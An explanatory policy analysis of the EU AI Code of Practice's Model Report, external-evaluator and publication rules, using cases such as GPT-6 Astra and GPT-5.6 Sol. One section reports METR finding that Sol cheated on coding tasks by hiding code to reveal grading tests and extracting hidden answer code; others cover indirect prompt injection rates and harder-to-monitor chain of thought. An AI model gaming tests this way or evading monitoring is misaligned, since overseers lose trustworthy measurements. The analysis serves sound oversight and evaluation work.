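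OpenAI dealt with some of these problems in its tests of Astra. In one test, automated attackers could read Astra's answers and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI reported the results by how many attempts an attacker was allowed, and Astra passed at a given number only if it resisted every attempt. This measure is more relevant to severe harms than an average refusal rate. OpenAI ran the test without the separate screening programs it uses in its products, so the results cover only one layer of protection.

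OpenAI did report an average for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. At the new rate, about 21 in 10,000 such attacks would succeed, compared with about 377 before.

### What goes into the Model Report

In its Model Report, a signatory must give the AI Office its test results and the argument it bases on them. It may refer to information it has already sent instead of repeating it, and smaller companies may give less detail.

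Under Measure 7.1, the signatory describes the model's design, training, abilities and tendencies, and how these differ from those of the signatory's other models. It explains how people use the model or are likely to use it, including to develop, oversee or test other models. It must also set out how it intends the model to behave. This includes the principles the model should follow, how it should weigh conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse to discuss, and the system prompt, which is the instructions the model receives before a conversation begins.

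Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and to describe its safety margin, which is an allowance for things like weak elicitation, safeguards that attackers bypass and abilities that improve after the assessment. The signatory must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

The signatory must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, a provider might argue that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen because it is poor at solving laboratory problems. That argument might fail if the provider gave the model a specialised biology tool, or if someone found a better way to prompt it. Because the conditions are written down, the AI Office can later check whether any of them has occurred without first redoing the whole assessment.

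A signatory reports most of its evidence under Measure 7.3. It must explain how it identified the risks, what it assumed about the model's use, and how likely and severe it thinks each harm is. It may express likelihood and severity in words, such as "moderate", or in figures. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. This comparison shows the AI Office how much the case for release depends on the safeguards.

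The signatory must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each evaluation, it describes the tasks, method, scoring and elicitation. It also compares scores across model versions and test settings and, where applicable, with a human baseline, which is the score people get on the same test. Without that baseline, it may be impossible to tell whether a score of 60% is alarming. Requiring all relevant results should prevent a signatory from reporting only its most reassuring tests, although the signatory is the first to judge which results are relevant.

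The Code also calls for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection keeps the provider from choosing flattering examples, but five samples can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model cheats in 10% of its runs, five random samples will contain no cheating 59% of the time. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring the signatory to add any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and to supply a sufficiently large number of further random samples if the AI Office asks.

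The signatory then describes its safeguards, explains why they are robust enough under attack and states their limitations. The Code's example of a limitation is that training a model on cases of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to spot. The signatory must also say which attackers its security measures are meant to keep out, and how they do so. It describes in general terms how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ in abilities and tendencies, and what new safeguards it intends to add. Under the Code, the AI Office should read this part knowing that plans may change.

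Finally, under Measure 7.5, developers should report anything about the model that changes the wider picture of systemic risk, such as a much more efficient design or a chain of thought that is harder for people to read. Astra is probably an example, since OpenAI disclosed that its reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about the content of its chain of thought in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. If this trend continues in later models, chain-of-thought monitoring, a safeguard that several developers rely on, will become weaker.

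The reports of any independent external evaluators also go into the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows.

### How the Model Report compares with the STREAM standard

The Code doesn't specify how much detail is enough when a signatory describes how it "conducted" or "scored" a test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a more specific standard for public reports on chemical and biological benchmarks in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and arrived at 28 criteria. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets, half a point for each it partially meets and none for those it misses.

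The criteria fall into six groups: the threat that a test is relevant to, how its designers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's performance, baseline performance and the interpretation of the results. Under each one, McCaslin and colleagues set a minimum standard and a higher one for full credit. For example, a developer must at least state whether the version it tested was identical to the released model and which safeguards were active. To get full credit, a developer that tested only an earlier version must also estimate how much that version's ability differs from the released model's.

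STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could run a badly designed test and still get full marks if it described the test well enough for readers to see the flaws. The Code requires the test itself to be rigorous.

| | Model Report under the Code | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All relevant evaluations, for every systemic risk | Chemical and biological benchmarks |
| Examples | At least five random samples per evaluation, and more on request | At least one question and answer, with a statement of whether it is representative for full credit |
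| Meaning of a score | Risk tiers, which the signatory defines in its Framework | The scores that would show a capability to be present or absent, and whether the developer set them beforehand |
| Grading | How the signatory scored the test | Also who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Statistical uncertainty | No express duty to report it for each result | Measures of uncertainty and the number of runs |
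| Human baseline | Comparison with the model's score, where applicable | Also who took part and how the developer recruited and tested them, or why there was no baseline |
| Interpretation | Why the risk is acceptable, and what would undo that conclusion | What would disprove the conclusions, how long staff had to interpret the results, and notable disagreements |
| Safeguards | All of them, with their limitations | Those active during the test |
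| Future | Development plans for the next six months | Predictions of near-term performance |

The biggest practical difference may be the treatment of thresholds. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a developer that registers in advance what it will conclude from a multiple-choice test of laboratory skills. A score below 60%, the level of science students without specialist training, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skills. A higher score would be weak evidence that it has them, and would call for further tests. This commitment makes it hard for the developer to decide, after the model scores 65%, that only 80% would have been worrying. The Code requires tiers for each specified risk, but it does not expressly require developers to set a threshold for each test before running it.

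STREAM's questions about interpretation would also be useful to the AI Office. The Code does not expressly require a signatory to report, for example, that a team received its final results two days before release, or that one of its biologists thought the model more dangerous than the report concluded. The AI Office might still learn such facts from the signatory's account of how it decided to go ahead.

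The two documents also have different readers. The AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. McCaslin and colleagues wrote for developers that publish their results, so they let a developer leave out sensitive details if an independent party receives them and makes a statement about them in the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, argues that more detailed public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest better methods. Even a complete Model Report would not allow this, because it is confidential.

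A signatory can use STREAM as a checklist for the biological part of its Model Report. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to suit other subjects, such as cybersecurity, but warn that meeting them would not be enough for uplift studies or red teaming.

### Counting refusals as correct answers

Even a well-run test can produce different scores, depending on how the developer counts answers that are neither right nor wrong, such as refusals. OpenAI used four tests to decide whether Astra could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. It compared each score with an indicative threshold based on the performance of human experts. Astra refused many questions, so OpenAI reported one score that counted refusals as failures and another that counted them as successes.

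| Test | Threshold | Refusals counted as failures | Refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed two thresholds on the unadjusted scores and three on the adjusted ones. The difference came from a 60-question test of tacit knowledge, the practical knowledge that people usually pick up by doing the work. Astra's score on this test was 38 before adjustment and 54 after, because the adjusted score counted 16 refusals or cautious, incomplete replies as successes.

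The adjustment errs on the side of caution. OpenAI wanted to know what the model might be able to do if someone got round its refusals, and the adjusted score is an upper bound on that. In a test of safeguards, by contrast, counting a refusal as a success measures how well the model resists misuse. A reader who sees "90% success" therefore needs to know which kind of test it was.

SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, instead excluded refused questions from its scores. On the tacit knowledge test, this method would give 38 correct answers out of 44, or about 86%, still above the threshold. The method rests on the assumption that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others, which may be wrong because the most dangerous questions could also be the hardest.

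OpenAI's method can make a new model appear more dangerous than earlier ones only because it is more cautious. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, so its adjusted scores rose even where its knowledge may not have. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps mostly to its safety training.

Testing a helpful-only version would have avoided much of this guesswork, and OpenAI reported results from one for several of its tests for the higher, Critical threshold. For the High threshold, the choice of method probably made little difference to the decision. OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution, and said that studies in real laboratories might change that conclusion. It also thinks that two of the tests may now be so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models. But for a model closer to the threshold, how the developer treats 16 questions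 could determine which safeguards it considers necessary, so a Model Report should give both scores and the number of refusals.

### Three time horizons for one model

GPT-5.6 Sol was harder for METR to score. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day.

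METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

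| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate, nearly seven working weeks, is more than 20 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs of the same model. Transformer placed Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos on the lowest estimate. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

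Each method is defensible. Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for work it did not do, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success shows how often the model could get the graded result by any means. That may be the right measure for cyber offence, since an attacker does not care whether a model follows the rules. But the resulting figure is poor evidence of how well a model handles long projects, because breaking into a test's scoring system is a different skill from finishing a month-long software project.

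Excluding the runs in which Sol cheated is the least informative of the three options, although it may look like a neutral compromise. Sol cheated on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring strong models, and excluding those runs left METR with no data on those tasks. The upper end of the resulting confidence interval is more than 800 times the lower end.

The estimates also depend on how well METR detects cheating. If it missed any runs in which the model cheated, those runs counted as honest successes and raised even the lowest estimate. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get a different rate.

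A signatory that put only the 11.3-hour figure in its Model Report would have followed METR's standard method but left out much of what the AI Office needed. The Code requires the signatory to explain how it scored the test. It would also require the most revealing transcripts of the cheating if these materially informed the understanding of a risk such as loss of control. Because the result depends so heavily on one choice, the provider should report all three figures, along with the rate of cheating and how the cheating was detected.

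METR had to base its judgement of Sol on other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research.

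## Choosing external evaluators and giving them access before release

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol as an outside evaluator. The AI Act does not generally require providers to use outside testers, but Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own staff, unless one of two exemptions applies. The external tests must meet the same standards of rigour and elicitation as the internal ones, so a brief, informal trial by a few specialists would not be enough.

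Because the duty applies to each risk, a signatory will usually need more than one evaluator. SecureBio could cover biological weapons, for example, but someone else would probably have to cover cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

### When a signatory can skip external tests

A signatory does not need external tests for a particular risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or one that has gone through the full risk assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. The signatory must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes that a company knows its own models well enough.

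The signatory then compares the two models. Under Appendix 2.2, the new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to occur. It must also score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, although Samwald and colleagues allow small gains that do not materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

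A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could pass this comparison, but a new flagship usually could not, because developers release flagships to beat their earlier models' scores. The result can also differ by risk. If a model was much better than its predecessor at finding software flaws but no better at biology, the signatory would need external tests for cyber offence but perhaps not for biological weapons.

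A reference model from before July 2025 may never have been tested externally, so a signatory could in theory skip external testing for both that model and its new one. This loophole is probably small, since few new models score as low as a model that old. If a reference model loses its status, for instance because a serious danger is discovered, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

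A signatory can also go ahead without external tests if it searched for qualified evaluators early and failed to appoint any. The Code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify its use of the exemption in the Model Report.

A signatory could easily abuse this exemption by offering terms that no serious evaluator could accept, such as three days of access and no right to publish. The Code does not expressly deal with that case, so the AI Office should look at the terms of a failed call as well as its length. It should also check when the search began, because a 20-day call followed by a 20-day test takes eight working weeks. A company that began looking a month before launch could hardly claim to have searched early.

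### Qualifications, access and time

Evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, be skilled and experienced in testing models, and have appropriate information security. If they will see commercially confidential information, they must also agree to protect it. Security matters because testers can themselves cause harm. According to a headline in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the testing firm Irregular was the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents with models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

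The signatory must give external evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, by the same standards as for its internal testers, so the example of at least 20 business days applies to them too. Depending on the risk, they may also need access to the model's activations (its internal calculations as it processes text), gradients (which show how changes to the model would affect its answers) and logits (the raw scores for each possible next word). The information they receive can include the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results.

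The Code doesn't specify which tests require which kind of access. API access may be enough for an evaluator who only measures how often a model gives dangerous answers. But an evaluator who suspects that the model behaves better when it detects a test may need access to its activations, because its written reasoning can be misleading.

Deeper access also makes it easier for someone to steal the model. The signatory may therefore run background checks on people who could access unreleased weights, and must put appropriate security measures in place for the tests. The signatory should not use these measures as an excuse to give every evaluator minimal access. For example, an evaluator can work on the company's premises or hardware without taking a copy of the model.

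The signatory must not store or analyse evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise the company could learn the test questions and train the model on them, or prepare its rebuttal before the evaluators had finished. Companies often log conversations to detect misuse, so they may need to set up separate accounts for evaluators before the tests begin.

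### Who counts as independent

The Code defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, with protections including contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies.

A paid contractor can probably meet this definition, which rules out financial dependence rather than payment. A firm that earns 2% of its income from OpenAI can afford to lose the work, but one that earns 60% probably cannot. The contract also should not tie the fee to the result or let the client edit the conclusions.

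Accenture, a consulting company that Anthropic has hired to evaluate its safety practices, is a harder case. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic to survive, but it has a commercial reason not to embarrass a partner. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The Code does not require this. If Anthropic wanted to count Accenture's work towards Appendix 3.5, it would need to show the AI Office how the contract and Accenture's conflict-of-interest policy protected the conclusions.

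An unpaid non-profit can more easily show that it is financially independent, but it may rely on the developer for free computing power and access to the next model. Free computing power alone cannot disqualify it, because the Code obliges signatories to give evaluators adequate resources. It is harder to rule out the influence of fear of losing future access. A non-profit that refuses payment must also find donors to fund work that mainly serves a very rich industry. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model, according to Formosa Deportiva's repost of the CNBC story, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

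A government institute should usually qualify because it doesn't depend on the developer for its budget or management. Its own government may influence what it tests or publishes, but the definition covers only control by the signatory. The institute may still hesitate to publish a harsh finding if the developer can deny it access to the next model.

### What different testers can establish

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between confirmatory and robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support its conclusions, and they may repeat some of the tests. In a robustness assessment, they use their own methods to test how well the developer's assessment holds up. A confirmatory assessment can reveal a scoring mistake, but it is less likely to reveal a danger that the developer didn't think to test for.

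Individual experts are good at finding particular failures. A virologist might notice that an answer supplies the one step a novice would get wrong, even though the rest is in textbooks. OpenAI had more than fifty experts test GPT-4. Their findings can prove that a failure is possible, but a few dozen people trying whatever occurs to them cannot measure how often a failure happens or rule one out.

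A contracted firm can run thousands of attacks, repeat them after the developer has fixed a safeguard and report a success rate. But it usually tests only what the developer pays it to test. If it is hired to test a chatbot's refusals, its report will not show whether someone who stole the model could remove them by fine-tuning.

Non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research develop specialised tests and use them on several companies' models, which lets readers compare developers. But they are small and often have to trust what the developer tells them. For example, METR's overall judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol rested partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

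The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use secret information to assess risks to national security. For example, an institute that knows how a hostile state makes nerve agents can judge whether a model's advice would help that state, which a university chemist may be unable to do. But the institute may be unable to publish its evidence, so the public has to take more on trust.

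An auditor checks whether a developer's claims are true and whether it follows its own policies. By reading internal records and interviewing staff, an auditor could discover that the developer left a bad test result out of its report or overruled a safety team. The auditor would also have to test the model to learn much about what it can do.

### Outside reports and the right to publish them

Under Measure 7.4, a signatory must include in its Model Report any available reports from the external evaluators and independent security reviewers. It must also use the Code's qualification criteria to explain why it chose each evaluator. Another measure requires it to describe the access and resources it provided.

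A signatory may instead arrange for the evaluators to describe their access directly to the AI Office when it submits the Model Report. This seems the better option, since the evaluators know what they asked for and did not get. The AI Office has already asked about external evaluation in its recent requests for information, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, in a Euronews report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

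The signatory must include outside reports, but only to the extent that doing so respects existing confidentiality obligations and lets the evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings. Including a report does not imply that the signatory agrees with it.

The Code's wording on publication prevents a signatory from using the Model Report to take over an evaluator's findings, but it does not clearly give the evaluator a right to publish them. An evaluator whose contract forbids disclosure may already have given up control over publication. Evaluators should therefore negotiate the right to publish before they start, and limit the confidentiality clause to specific information, such as the model's design, rather than their conclusions. The Code has stronger protections for evaluators who test a model after its release.

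### External testing in practice

In 2025, external tests tended to come late. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. A developer that learns of a serious problem a week before launch has little time to fix it and strong reasons to launch anyway. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that when developers shared confidential information with outsiders, they usually did so under one-off contracts whose terms were rarely public.

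The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) used the Code's requirements to compare eight companies, looking at Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max. The Code is a useful standard for comparison, but it was not binding on all of them. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed it, and Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 came out before it existed.

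By 2026, outside testers had looked at several of the most capable models, but their access varied widely. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April and published its assessment the week after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait until September to test the later Mythos 5.

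| Model | Outside tester | Timing and version | What the tester published | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | April 2026, preview version | Its own assessment | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | 2026, more than 100 coding tasks | Three time horizons and an account of the cheating | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5 | AISI | 2026 | A post on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" | ITPro |
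| Claude Mythos 5 | ENISA | Months after release | Still testing on 10 September 2026 | Business Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Before release | Not covered by ITPro | ITPro |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | US organisations, but not AISI or ENISA | Before release | Unclear | ITPro and Business Standard |

News reports of these tests rarely mention how long the testers had or which safeguards were active. Without the duration, it is hard to judge the tests against the Code's example of 20 business days. A developer could add both facts to its system card in two sentences.

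### The dispute over British access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving AISI access to it. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had given access to similar American organisations and that this was the first time AISI had not tested an Anthropic model before release. OpenAI released Astra the same week and had let AISI test it beforehand. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, cited the Astra test as evidence that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models.

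The dispute grew after 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and OpenAI declined to comment.

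The explanations were incomplete. A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with allies, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. That policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of Astra, unless US authorities had already finished reviewing it. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". That statement doesn't explain the restriction. Anthropic had also limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but AISI had still tested it.

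On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes this to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, and says the reversal covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* gives a similar account, but both rely on the Telegraph. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when The Business Times published *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

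Butcher and LBC also link the White House's request to Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. They may be right, but Anthropic launched that model more than three weeks before Politico revealed the request, and did not mention any request when it publicly explained the decision. Even after the reversal, giving AISI access remains voluntary for developers.

A signatory that loses a government tester does not necessarily breach the Code, which requires qualified independent evaluators but does not require them to be from government. But it could breach the Code if it had relied on AISI alone for one of the four specified risks and lost access two weeks before launch. The exemption for a failed search might not apply, because the signatory would not have searched early for anyone else. Having a second evaluator ready for each risk would be a sensible precaution.

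### What access the EU has had

The EU has had less access than the UK, even though only the EU has binding rules for these models. In April 2026, Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic about Mythos Preview, and it had not been able to test the model. The AI Office was in contact with Anthropic about the Code but, The Decoder reported, did not answer when asked whether it had access to the model.

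In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission had not yet decided who would get the model, but a spokesperson named the AI Office and ENISA among the possible recipients. The Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without reaching an agreement.

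Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access in late May. Months of negotiation over the terms followed, complicated by temporary US restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, but not Mythos 5.1. It already had OpenAI's latest models, including Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). It is unclear whether ENISA received Astra before its public release.

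There seems to be no public report of the AI Office itself testing a frontier model before release. Signatories must give it a Model Report, but they don't have to give it early access to the model. The AI Office can now use its enforcement powers to evaluate a model, but before a release it still depends largely on what the developer and its chosen evaluators report.

### Four levels of assurance

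Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies as well as individual models. A model can cause harm inside a company before its release, for example by helping to sabotage the next model, and a test of the finished product would miss this. The auditors would check the company's claims about misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as dependence on AI.

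They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risk across the company.

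At AAL-3 the auditor would take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 it could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet. An auditor would need a way to confirm, for example, that the company had shown it every large training run and had not swapped one model for another.

Readers of a Model Report could use a label such as AAL-1 to tell how thorough an external review was. Without such labels, two developers could both claim that outsiders had "reviewed" their models, even if one reviewer had tested a chatbot for a week and the other had spent months reading internal records. Meeting Appendix 3.5 would not by itself take a company to AAL-2, because the appendix covers testing models, not checking how the company makes decisions.

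One objection is that there are too few qualified auditors. If governments or customers demanded audits before there were more, companies might turn to firms that do quick, superficial checks. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and propose an accreditation scheme and a body to supervise auditors. Those institutions would take time to build, and an audit's findings can go out of date within days of a change to the model.

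Auditors also have a reason to be lenient if the companies they audit choose and pay them. The proposed remedies include disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from looking for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it audits. These would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it while companies still paid their auditors. The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might do such audits, so some contributors could benefit from the proposal.

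Safety claims rest on judgements, such as what counts as conclusive evidence and when to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers do not have to disclose these judgements as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her criticism applies less to signatories, who must explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed and keep track of key decisions for the AI Office. But the public sees little of this, and companies may describe the same choice in ways that are hard to compare.

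### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators embedded in the company access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. These evaluators could watch a model's development, talk to staff and see how the company responded to warnings, instead of receiving a finished model shortly before launch.

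Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version could not have caught what led to that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and that models may recognise when someone is testing them. The argument is fairly persuasive, although Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

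Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

The terms for METR are unusually generous. Six of its employees have desks at Anthropic, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot see some information, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and, in general, model architecture. METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto them and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it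 can say so publicly, but it cannot reveal the redacted material.

These terms go further than the Code's wording on publication. They would also help Anthropic argue that METR is independent, even though its staff use Anthropic's offices and computers. However, an embedded team does not automatically satisfy Appendix 3.5. The team might spend its time reviewing Anthropic's procedures, and Anthropic would still need qualified evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk.

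Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can compel a bank to act, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also objects to the team's size. He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. Banks have larger teams, rotating staff and decades of experience. Krell still prefers the arrangement to none, but thinks readers should treat its findings as those of a pilot.

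Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed a public alternative, in which EU safety teams would work inside the companies. This would address the objection that developers choose their own inspectors. But it would require many more specialists than the AI Office now has, and American companies and the US government might well resist it.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 16 November, it signed agreements with four independent assessors for what it called the first phase of embedded assessments. They include METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible and their projects valuable, but argues that the agreements do not give them the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White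 House Accord of 29 September, in which companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible and hopes the pilot will lead to employee-level access.

Staff also need to feel free to talk to the evaluators. That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Formosa Deportiva reported that OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors. Whichever side is right, an embedded evaluator will learn less if employees do not know what they are allowed to tell it, so an access agreement should state this in writing and protect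 employees who rely on it.

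## Deciding what to publish and what to leave out

After testing, a signatory reports its own results and those of its external evaluators to the AI Office in the Model Report. It must then decide how much to publish, which the Code covers in one paragraph, Measure 10.2.

### What Measure 10.2 requires

Signatories promise to publish summarised versions of their Framework and Model Reports, and of later updates, "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". This condition covers both whether they publish anything and how much. They can publish the summaries on their websites.

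A published summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safety and security measures in place. In their glossary, Samwald and colleagues define "including" as introducing a minimum and extend each definition to other grammatical forms of the word, so a summary must contain at least these two descriptions.

That minimum is low. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, a company could meet it by writing that it had assessed the four specified risks and that the model had reached its highest tier for cyber offence. It could add that it relied on refusal training, live monitoring and vetted access, and considered the remaining risk acceptable. Such a summary would include no success rates or test names. Most of the figures in a long system card go beyond what Measure 10.2 clearly requires.

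The signatory may remove material only to keep its safety and security measures effective or to protect sensitive commercial information, not to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. Sensitive commercial information more plausibly means things like the model's architecture, training methods and unreleased products than bad results that could drive customers away. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to describe their results, and they could remove any result that mattered if the risk of losing customers made it commercially sensitive.

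Measure 10.2 doesn't require signatories to mark what they remove from a summary, but they should do so where they can. Otherwise, readers may assume that the summary is complete. If a company says, for example, that it has left out two cyber results until a software maker fixes a flaw, readers can allow for the gap.

A signatory need not summarise the Model Report for a similarly safe or safer model, and it need not summarise its Framework if all of its models qualify as such. It loses the Framework exemption if even one flagship is materially riskier than earlier models, so the exemption will mostly help companies behind the frontier.

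It is less clear how the exemption applies when a model qualifies for one risk but not another. Appendix 2.2 compares models one risk at a time, whereas Measure 10.2 refers to a similarly safe or safer model without separating the risks. The most sensible reading is that the signatory can leave out the risks for which the model qualifies but must still consider publishing a summary of the others.

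### A narrow and a wide reading

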